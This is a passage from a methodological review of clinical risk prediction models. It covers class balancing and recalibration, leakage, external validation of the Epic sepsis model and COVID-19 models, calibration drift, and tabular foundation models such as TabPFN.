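Without balancing, the typical intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing never raised the typical AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it. The drop is unsurprising, because with 2,500 patients and a 1% event rate, undersampling leaves about 50 patients to fit a model with as many as 24 predictors. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, also made the predicted risks too extreme, probably because the software counts copied or synthetic patients as additional data.

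The same researchers showed, using data on ovarian tumours, that lowering the threshold can achieve the purpose of balancing. At a threshold of 50%, a model fitted to the original data found 31% of the cancers. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the proportion of cancers in the development data, gave about the same sensitivity and specificity as balancing, roughly 70% to 75% for each, without changing the predicted risks. After balancing, the models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, so using them at those thresholds would have been worse than operating on nobody.

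### Flexible models and the case for recalibration

In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the simulations to support vector machines, random forests, boosted trees and two algorithms with built-in balancing. They used event rates of 50%, 20% and 2%, and generated 2,000 data sets in each of 18 scenarios. Balancing again produced risk estimates that were too high. At an event rate of 2%, it slightly improved the AUROC of random forests and support vector machines but worsened that of boosted trees. Even models trained without balancing had unstable calibration curves at that rate, so leaving the data unbalanced does not guarantee accurate risk estimates.

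In the simulations, only the random forest with oversampling did not overestimate risk, probably because identical copies of a patient always end up in the same final group. If the groups are tiny, a patient with the event is already in a group with a 100% event rate, which more copies cannot raise. But when this method was used to predict deaths among intensive care patients in Boston, it also overestimated risk.

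A developer can balance the data and then recalibrate the model. For random undersampling and oversampling, adding logit(π) back to every logit is enough in principle. In 2024, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues proposed a correction of this kind in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* and found that it generally improved calibration without changing the AUROC. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, re-estimating the model's intercept in the original development data brought the calibration intercept back to between −0.07 and 0.03 in nearly every scenario.

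Carriero and colleagues are more pessimistic and report that recalibration often failed to restore good calibration. But they adjusted only the intercept, which cannot correct a wrong slope. Liu used Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which can also change the spread of the risks. After SMOTE, these reduced the expected calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021 and 0.025, respectively. Both were below the 0.052 for models trained without balancing, though those models had not been recalibrated. Adding back logit(π) did not help after SMOTE. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing the distribution of predictors among patients with the event, as well as the number of such patients. That is plausible, but Liu tested the correction on boosted trees that were poorly calibrated even without balancing, and no correction for the event rate could have fixed that.

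Recalibration can undo most of the damage from balancing the classes, but balancing is worth the extra step only if it improves the model in some other way. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a logistic regression for stroke patients had a Brier score of 0.180 with SMOTE, 0.123 after recalibration, and 0.122 without SMOTE. Across ten medical data sets, Andersen and colleagues found that the three balancing methods lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.010 on average. The one clear gain was for a forest predicting low blood glucose in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. The developers had 3.7 million measurements, so they could discard most of them and still have enough to train the model. After recalibration, that forest might well be better than one trained without undersampling.

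Few developers who balance their data check how this affects the predicted risks. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies of SMOTE, and none reported a measure of calibration. Four of the studies reviewed in *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* had resampled their patients, and none of the four had examined calibration or recalibrated their models.

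### Leakage

Balancing can also spoil the test if the developer does it before splitting the data. Vandewiele and colleagues (2021), in *Overly optimistic prediction results on imbalanced data*, traced near-perfect results on preterm birth to this mistake. The studies used a public set of 300 electrical recordings from the wombs of pregnant women, 38 of whom gave birth early. To match the other 262 recordings, oversampling has to include each preterm recording about seven times. If a random fifth of the enlarged data then becomes the test set, the chance that a preterm recording in it has no copy in the development data is 0.2⁶, or less than one in 10,000. A fully grown random forest would therefore classify nearly all of them correctly, even if the recordings contained no information about preterm birth. When Vandewiele and colleagues oversampled only the development data, the near-perfect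 performance disappeared.

This is leakage, in which information from the test data, or from after the moment of prediction, gets into the model. It can also happen without balancing. One of Andersen and colleagues' data sets covers 27,829 weeks of glucose readings from only 205 people. If a developer split such data by week instead of by person, the same people would appear in both the training and test data, and a flexible model could score well by fitting patterns specific to them.

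Leakage from the future is harder to spot because the split may be perfectly clean. Suppose a model predicts which of 1,000 people will be diagnosed with high blood pressure within a year, and 100 of them are. The predictors include prescriptions, and by mistake some date from after the diagnosis. As a result, 60 of the 100 have a blood pressure drug on record, compared with 9 of the other 900. That one predictor has an AUROC of 0.80:

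½ × (1 + 0.60 − 0.01) = 0.795

When the model was used in practice, the drug would not be on record yet, so the predictor would be worthless. Neither more patients nor shrinkage would reduce this kind of optimism. Bootstrap correction and cross-validation would both reproduce the 0.80, because the misdated prescriptions are in every resample and every test fold. To find the error, someone has to check when each entry was made.

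## What happened when models met new hospitals, 2020 to 2026

Predictors recorded too late to be useful may have made one of the most widely used prediction models in American medicine look better than it was. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and doctors often struggle to recognize it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a penalized logistic regression that gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although researchers outside the company had hardly tested it.

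### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a score of 6 or higher, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, but only 843 of them involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

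Staff would therefore have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already treating most of the 843. Only 183, or one for every 38 patients flagged, had not received antibiotics in time.

University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains much of the gap between the two AUROCs. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the doctor's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores calculated after doctors had acted. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had already ordered them. Such a score may predict sepsis billing codes very well, but it gives that doctor no new information. Overfitting is a less likely explanation, since Epic had data from 405,000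 patient encounters.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to assess many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might have missed. The last point is fair, although a hospital would have to decide whether finding each of those patients is worth 38 assessments. The point about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more than 67% of cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

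Results elsewhere were similar on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

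### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, built from boosted trees, that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The third column below gives the score at which it detected 60% of cases.

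| Health system | AUROC | Score for 60% of cases | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, so the new version is clearly better. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases, because a score of 37 evidently does not mean the same thing in both places.

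The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the new version is unreliable then if the patient has no blood count yet. In Michigan these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. The model detected 60% of the rest, or 42% of the total. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the study's definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

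A model that produces a new score every 15 minutes is also hard to summarize in one AUROC. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned second version on 31,951 hospitalizations near Boston. They first used each patient's highest score, as most researchers do, taking it from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. They then tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

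Part of the difference arises because patients with more scores have more chances to cross the alert threshold. Eight hours contain 32 scores, but the typical patient without sepsis stayed 4.7 hours and had about 19. If each score independently had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a worthless model would flag 27% of patients with 32 scores and 17% of those with 19, and so appear to discriminate. The hourly figure is closer to what a doctor needs to know when an alert appears, but it still depends on the time windows the analyst chooses, and tuning might have improved it. Wong and colleagues also analysed individual scores in the four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

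### COVID-19 models

Developers of COVID-19 models had far less data and time than Epic. Laure Wynants and colleagues reviewed these models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which they updated as new studies appeared. By early April 2020, the review already covered 66 models. Of these, 47 diagnosed the disease, mostly from scans, 16 predicted its course, and 3 estimated risk in the general population. Moons and colleagues report that researchers published 381 prognostic models in the first 15 months of the pandemic.

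The review's final update assessed 606 developments or validations of prognostic models and rated 545 of them (90%) at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the study could have distorted the reported performance. The most common reasons were too few patients (408) and an inadequate evaluation of performance (338). Another team set out to test the models that predicted death. It could not exclude those at high risk of bias because, as *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* explains, this would have removed every model in the July 2020 update.

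A high risk of bias does not prove that a model is bad, but tests in new patients were not very reassuring. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of one of the mortality models, developed by Wang and colleagues, in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The intervals below show the range of results that another hospital could expect.

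| Measure | Average | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| C statistic | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Observed deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

### Telling the causes apart

The results in the last two rows of the table probably have different causes. The slope was well below 1 nearly everywhere, which suggests a fault in the model, most likely overfitting. But overfitting cannot explain why one hospital might have a quarter of the expected deaths and another nearly twice the expected number, so those differences must come from the hospitals, their patients or the stage of the pandemic.

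A different event rate is the simplest of these to correct. In a study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Suppose a model developed at the specialist centres used predictors that explained none of this difference. At the other hospitals its odds would be too high by a factor of:

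(0.26/0.74) / (0.10/0.90) = 3.2

If patients with a predicted risk of 30% had a true risk of about 12%, a new intercept would correct the predictions. A model's c statistic can also fall when the new patients are more alike than those it was developed on. In tests of 104 cardiovascular models, the median c statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and greater similarity among patients accounted for about a third of the fall.

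Differences in measurement are harder to find, because two hospitals can record different things under the same column name. When 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals recorded whether women with ovarian tumours used hormonal therapy, the proportion recorded as using it ranged from about 0 to 20% across clinicians. Some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model can perform worse where predictors are measured more accurately, because its coefficients were estimated from less accurate measurements.

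Flexible models that use images can pick up such differences without anyone noticing. Van Calster and colleagues cite a neural network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays, which had a c statistic of 0.78. The statistic fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight and similar characteristics, and to 0.52, hardly better than guessing, when they also matched them on hospital details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order. The network had apparently learned which patients doctors sent to which machine. Testing on a random split of the data could not reveal this, because the test images came from the same machines.

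These causes often occur together. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports a random forest for thyroid cancer that had an AUROC close to 0.90 at a new hospital. But its calibration slope there was 0.304, and only 61% of the expected events occurred. An external test shows that something is wrong, but finding the reason requires comparing the patients, definitions and dates.

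### Calibration drift

A model's calibration can also worsen over time in the hospitals that already use it. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. In British and Irish data on 317,292 operations, its average predicted risk was 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, but only 2.8% of patients died. The patients had become older and in some ways sicker, so the model predicted higher risks for them, while surgery and aftercare had become safer. The c statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so monitoring discrimination alone would not have revealed the problem.

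Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, asked whether flexible models stay better calibrated over time than regressions. They built models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012. Over that time the proportion of patients who developed a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The c statistics stayed at around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated risk. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that compares seven methods on similar data, found less drift in random forests and neural networks than in regressions.

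That is plausible when the mix of patients changes but the risk for each kind of patient does not. A model will then stay calibrated if it has captured the right nonlinear effects and interactions, but not if it has averaged over them. If the risks themselves change, for example because surgery becomes safer for everyone, no method of fitting will keep the model calibrated.

Flexible models do not always outperform regression. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a hospital readmission study by Iwagami and colleagues in which regression had calibration slopes of about 1 in later patients, while boosted trees and random forests had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. The lower slopes may reflect overfitting present from the start rather than drift.

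Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organization. Calibration often deteriorated before discrimination did, and the deterioration was more closely associated with changes in workflow, such as missing or late data, than with changes in the patients. If this holds elsewhere, it could help hospitals notice problems sooner, because they can count missing inputs immediately but may wait months for outcomes. However, four anonymous systems in one organization are limited evidence, and missing data may accompany a problem without causing it.

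### Why one validation is never enough

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no model is ever truly validated. Patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time, so each test shows how a model performs in only one place and period. Even good results in dozens of hospitals would not guarantee good results in the next one. They also question journals that require an external validation in every article about a new model, since developers can then report whichever single test went well.

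This argument does not make all models equally doubtful, though one could object that it leaves every medical finding unestablished and gives hospitals no point at which to stop testing. A model with similar results in 30 varied hospitals is a much safer choice than the COVID-19 model above, whose c statistic in a new hospital could be 0.63 or 0.87. Repeated testing estimates how much a model's performance varies between hospitals, which a single test cannot do however many patients it includes.

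Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend developing models on data from several centres, leaving out each centre in turn to see how much performance varies between centres. They also recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients before using it, then keep monitoring and updating it. Davis and colleagues add that updates should follow periods of rapid change, not just an annual schedule. Vaidya quotes a statement in which Epic now gives similar advice about local testing, but Wong and colleagues report that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them locally.

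Small hospitals will find this difficult because they have too few events for a precise test. They could pool their data with other hospitals, but they would have to assume that those hospitals are similar to their own.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

Better predictions do not always help patients, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model uses the tumour's growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. The hospital would therefore tend to withhold radiotherapy from these patients, even though their tumours respond better to it.

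Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Without it, only 20 of the second group survive. The model, trained on the old records, correctly predicts survival of 60% and 40%, and the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%.

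| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only those above 50% | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, and the AUROC rises because patients with poor predicted outcomes now do even worse.

Poor calibration would be a warning at first, since the model predicts 40% survival in a group where 20% survive. But a hospital that routinely recalibrates would lower the prediction to 20%. The model would then be perfectly calibrated and have a higher AUROC than before, and the records would seem to confirm that these patients are hardly worth treating.

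A model can also help patients and have a lower AUROC as a result. Suppose 100 untreated people each have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 each have a 10% risk. If doctors use a model to find the first group and give them a drug that halves their risk, they prevent 15 heart attacks, and the AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might withdraw it.

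van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after it changes who gets treated, the change cannot have affected the outcome. The reasoning is short. The predicted risk equals the event rate under the old treatment, and if it also equals the rate under the new one, the two rates are the same. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions, which goes too far. If radiotherapy had not helped the patients who no longer received it, the model would have spared them the side effects at no cost in survival, which was the hospital's aim.

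Their theorems cover a simple case in which the model has one yes-or-no predictor and doctors previously treated everyone or nobody. In their simulations, using a model could harm patients while its AUROC rose, even when treatment effects were not extreme. How often this happens in real hospitals is unknown, but the setting is realistic, because doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

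### What a randomized trial adds

A hospital could compare deaths before and after it introduces a model, but other things change in the meantime, as the EuroSCORE data show. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, which randomly assigns the model to some doctors or wards and not others. Randomizing whole groups makes sense because a doctor who has seen the model's predictions for some patients may start to treat others differently. In the radiotherapy example, six-month survival would be 40% with the model and 50% without it, so the trial would show the harm without anyone having to interpret the AUROC.

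In 2022, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues reported a randomized trial of alerts from Epic's first sepsis model in MetroHealth's emergency department. They randomized individual patients. For 285 patients, the record displayed the alert and the system also notified a pharmacist, while another 313 received standard care. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it (p = 0.039). Patients in the alert group also spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital (median 24.1 days against 22.5).

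The model discriminated poorly in Michigan but may have helped patients in Cleveland. Both can be true because the benefit depends on what staff do after an alert as well as on how often the alert is right. The trial cannot separate the model's contribution from the pharmacist's, and a result from one emergency department is weak evidence about hospital wards, where sepsis is harder to predict. The 2026 study of the second version did not measure whether that version improved patients' outcomes.

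### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask for

Two guidelines now set common standards for regression and machine learning. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins and colleagues published in 2024, lists 27 items that a study should report. It replaces a 2015 checklist written before machine learning was widespread in the field. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps readers judge whether to believe a study, since researchers can report even a badly designed study in full.

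PROBAST+AI has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Moons and colleagues separated the two because a careful evaluation can give a trustworthy estimate of a badly made model's performance. Many of the questions address problems that earlier sections described:

- Was the sample size reasonable, and did the developers deal with overfitting?
- Would the predictors be available when doctors use the model?
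- If the developers balanced a rare outcome, did they recalibrate the model afterwards?
- Did the evaluation avoid leakage, and did any resampling repeat every development step?
- Did the researchers assess calibration, discrimination and net benefit appropriately?

The questions about predictors and how researchers defined the outcome would have raised doubts about the first Epic model. None of the 34 questions covers whether using the model improved patients' health, so a study of a model like the radiotherapy one could satisfy them all.

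Reviews suggest that most studies have a high risk of bias. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, applied the original PROBAST to 152 machine learning models published in 2018 and 2019, and to 19 external validations. They rated 87% of these analyses at high risk of bias. The studies had too few events per candidate predictor for 56% of the models, handled missing data inadequately for 41%, and did not assess overfitting properly for 39%.

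Two reviews from 2026 found similar problems in narrower fields. *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity*, on heart damage from a type of cancer drug, found a risk of bias in every model, and only seven had been externally validated. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* covers seven models for dialysis patients with peritonitis, an abdominal infection. It rated five at high risk of bias and the risk for the other two as unclear. None had a complete report of calibration, a prospective validation or a study of its effect on patients. Both reviews include models that predate PROBAST+AI, so they cannot show whether the new guidelines are changing what researchers do.

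## Pretrained models and language models as risk predictors, 2022 to 2026

The most common fault in the COVID-19 models was having too few patients, and shrinkage cannot reliably make up for this. Since 2022 researchers have tried to add information from other sources by first training a neural network on simulated tables, on millions of other people's medical records or on ordinary text, and then applying it to the patients whose risk they want to predict.

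### A table as a prompt

The best-known network for tables is TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022. It is a tabular foundation model, meaning a network pretrained on many data tables that predicts on a new table without refitting. For pretraining, the developers' software creates a mechanism linking some predictors to an outcome and uses it to generate a table of artificial cases. The software then hides some of the outcomes and trains the network to predict them from the rest of the table. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes these mechanisms as a mixture of random neural networks and structural causal models, in which some variables cause others.

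Training stops after millions of such tables. An analyst then gives the network the whole development table of real patients, including their outcomes, and the predictors of a new patient. This is like giving a chatbot some examples and a question in one prompt. The network returns the new patient's predicted risk without changing its weights.

The first version was designed for about 1,000 rows, and a later one handles up to a million, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the company that makes it. The last step in TabPFN-3 is fairly easy to describe. The network gives each development patient i a weight wᵢ, which is larger for patients who resemble the new one, and averages their outcomes:

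predicted risk = Σ wᵢyᵢ

The weights add up to 1. A random forest also averages the outcomes of similar patients, but it learns which differences between patients matter from the development data alone. TabPFN starts with a general method for identifying these differences, learned from the simulated tables.

### Why pretraining might act like shrinkage

Pham, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, give the quantity that pretraining minimizes, which is the expected log score over the simulated tables. The log score is strictly proper, so the best possible prediction is the probability of the event given everything in the prompt. This is a Bayesian average over the mechanisms:

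risk = Σ (risk under a mechanism) × (probability of that mechanism given the development data)

Suppose there are only two possible mechanisms. In one, a blood marker has no effect and everyone has a risk of 20%. In the other, patients with the marker have a risk of 40%. If the development data make the two equally likely, a patient with the marker gets a predicted risk of 30%. With more data, one mechanism becomes much more probable, and the predicted risk moves towards 20% or 40%.

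The earlier model with 12 predictors shows how this resembles shrinkage. Its true coefficients had a typical size of 0.2 (since 12 × 0.2² = 0.48), and with 625 patients each estimate had a standard error of 0.1. If the coefficients in the simulated tables are also typically 0.2, and everything is normally distributed, Bayesian averaging multiplies each estimate by:

0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.80

That is exactly the shrinkage the model needed. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes and for simulated coefficients that are typically twice as large as the real ones.

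| Patients | Shrinkage needed | Simulations match | Simulated coefficients too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 625 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 2,500 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The amount of shrinkage depends on the simulations and the number of patients, so it does not vary from sample to sample as a bootstrap estimate does. But if the simulated tables are unlike medical ones, the shrinkage will be wrong, with the largest errors in small samples. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* warns that such a mismatch can harm both calibration and accuracy. In practice, the network also only approximates the Bayesian average.

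### A test against the true risks

This is hard to check in real patients because nobody knows their true risks. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) therefore used simulated patients. Ebrahim registered the protocol, including the rules for calling one model better than another, in October 2026, before the main run. The study compared TabPFN-3.5 and two similar models, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with Firth regression. Ebrahim re-estimated the regression's intercept so that its average predicted risk was correct.

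The 48 core scenarios combined four forms of the true equation, event rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, and development samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients. They used eight predictors, and the true risks had an AUROC of about 0.80. Ten further scenarios added complications, such as 22 columns of noise. The main measure was the integrated calibration index (ICI). It was calculated from the true risks instead of the outcomes, which avoids most of the ICI's upward bias in small test samples.

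A pretrained model counted as better or worse than Firth regression only if their average errors clearly differed by more than one percentage point, or by more than 0.3 points when the event rate was 3%.

| Model | Better | Equivalent | Worse | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| TabICLv2 | 4 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| Mitra-v2 | 2 | 44 | 0 | 2 |

All ten "better" results came from samples of 200 patients with a 3% event rate, or about six events per sample. "Equivalent" was defined so loosely that in 12 of the 48 scenarios, even predicting every patient's true risk would have counted as only equivalent to Firth regression.

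The calibration slopes look more like learned shrinkage. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, Firth regression had typical slopes of 0.72 to 0.75, so its predicted risks were much too extreme. TabICLv2 had slopes of 0.83 to 0.85. TabPFN-3.5 had slopes between 1.02 and 1.19 in samples of 200 and 500, so its predicted risks were, if anything, not extreme enough. But a typical slope near 1 can hide large errors in both directions. When Ebrahim compared the slopes' distance from 1 in each data set, every estimate at 200 patients favoured the pretrained models, but most of the comparisons were too imprecise to be conclusive.

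### When 3,000 patients were too few

Ebrahim also asked how often a model would be weakly calibrated, meaning that its average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the truth (0.3 points at the 3% event rate), its calibration intercept was within 0.1 of 0, and its slope was within 0.1 of 1. The table shows the percentage of 3,000-patient development samples that produced such a model.

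| Event rate | Firth, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35 to 50 | 1 to 3 |
| 10% | 63 to 78 | 8 to 13 |
| 30% | 75 to 83 | 29 to 39 |

Riley and colleagues' formulas would have required only 323 to 1,845 patients in these scenarios. The formulas are designed to give an average slope of about 0.9, which is at the edge of Ebrahim's limits, so a large share of samples of the recommended size would produce slopes outside those limits.

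The limits are strict, though. At an event rate of 3%, we expect 90 events among 3,000 patients. Chance variation in that number alone would put the intercept outside its limit in about a third of samples, even if the model were otherwise perfect. No fitting method can remove this kind of error, and neither can pretraining on simulated tables, because those tables contain no information about how common the event is in a particular hospital.

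When all the limits were doubled, none of the pretrained models needed a smaller sample than Firth regression. TabICLv2 needed a larger one for every combination of equation and event rate.

### A thousand random designs

Because any fixed set of scenarios may happen to suit one method, Ebrahim drew 1,000 more designs at random, with 150 to 4,000 patients, 4 to 30 predictors and event rates from 2% to 40%. The pretrained models did better in these designs. Their error was more than one percentage point lower than Firth regression's in 25% to 38% of designs, depending on the model, and never more than one point higher. Their calibration slopes were clearly closer to 1 than Firth regression's in 55% to 63% of designs and clearly further away in 4% to 5%.

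Most of the gains came in small samples with many predictors. Under the protocol, the results from the random designs take precedence as the general finding because those from the 48 scenarios did not agree with them closely enough. The study's title is therefore more negative about the pretrained models than its broadest evidence supports.

However, in the random designs Ebrahim compared the pretrained models only with Firth regression, which is not the strongest comparator in a small sample with 30 predictors because it shrinks coefficients only a little. Ridge regression shrinks them more. The statistical model fitted to the random designs also predicted small losses for the pretrained models at 3,000 patients.

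### A setting that made risks too low

TabICLv2's poor results in large samples seem to come mostly from one number. Its developers divide every logit by a temperature of 0.9, which makes the risks more extreme. For a patient with a risk of 3%:

logit(0.03)/0.9 = −3.476/0.9 = −3.862, or a risk of 2.1%

When the event is rare, nearly every logit is negative, so nearly every predicted risk falls. With 3,000 patients and a true event rate of 3%, TabICLv2's average predicted risk was about 2.4%.

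Ebrahim then changed the temperature to 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. With 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, this raised the share of models that achieved weak calibration from 8–13% to 62–71%, about the same as for the other methods. Giving TabPFN-3.5 a temperature of 0.9 made its average predicted risks less accurate in five of eight scenarios. A hospital that installed TabICLv2 might never learn that the temperature setting existed, and its effect would hardly show in the AUROC.

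### Recalibration on 100 or 500 patients

Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients made the pretrained models and Firth regression about equally accurate. Whether it helped depended on how good the model already was. For Firth regression developed on 200 patients with a 3% event rate, recalibration cut the average error from 1.9 to 0.8 percentage points. For most models developed on 3,000 patients from the same population, it increased the error by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points because it replaced a good estimate with one based on fewer patients.

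A sample of 100 patients was usually too small for recalibration. In one scenario with 500 development patients and a 10% event rate, recalibrating on 100 patients raised TabPFN-3.5's error from 1.5 to 3.5 points. A sample of that size would include only about ten events, so the standard error of the new intercept would be roughly 0.33, enough to change the odds by a factor of 1.4. Isotonic regression did worse than logistic recalibration at both sample sizes.

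Ebrahim also used four real data sets, though departures from the protocol make this part exploratory. In the International Stroke Trial, 80% of British patients had died or were dependent after six months, compared with 55% elsewhere. In a set of sepsis records, the death rate was 4.9% in the development group and 19% in the test group. If nothing else differed, these changes would produce calibration intercepts of about −1.2 and 1.5. Every model, pretrained or not, had intercepts close to these. The prompt contained only patients from the development population, so the networks had no information about the new event rate. Recalibration on 500 local patients cut the average error from more than 20 percentage points to about 2 in the stroke data, and from about 13 to about 3 in the sepsis data.

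### TabPFN on clinical data

*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) compared TabPFN with twelve other machine learning methods on twelve tasks, with 788 to 139,528 patients each. TabPFN beat the best of the others in only 16.7% of tasks, and most differences in AUROC were within 0.02. TabPFN typically took 5.5 times as long to run.

TabPFN came first on 2 of the 12 tasks (16.7%), which is a better result than it sounds, since each of the thirteen methods would come first on about one task if all were equally good. An analyst also does not know in advance which of the twelve rivals will win. Because TabPFN needs no tuning, coming within 0.02 of the best rival on most tasks would make it useful to a hospital without a statistician, but would not justify replacing a regression that already works.

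Sample size seems to matter again. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a small diabetes data set, against 0.828 for the better of two boosted tree methods, and 0.901 against 0.885 on a heart disease data set. These differences are within the reported variation. On two large collections of intensive care records, TabPFN-3 was clearly behind, with 0.792 against 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.759 against 0.792 on eICU.

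Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern across several collections of hospital records. TabPFN and related models did well with few patients. For very large data sets, some developers put only the patients most similar to the new one in the prompt. This worked less well as the records became more varied and the outcome rarer. One reason is that most of the thousands of items in a record are irrelevant to any one outcome, so patients can look alike without having similar risks. Another is that if 1% of patients have the event, a prompt of 100 patients has a 37% chance of containing no events. Pham and colleagues trained a better method for choosing similar patients, which increased the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 12.2% in relative terms when the outcome was extremely rare.

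Neither comparison focuses on calibration. Zhang and colleagues measured it and found that TabPFN had the best average rank on both log score and expected calibration error, but their tables contained numerical summaries of images, text and sound instead of patients' details. In the clinical studies that Ebrahim cites, TabPFN's calibration was sometimes good but worse for rare outcomes.

### Models pretrained on patient histories

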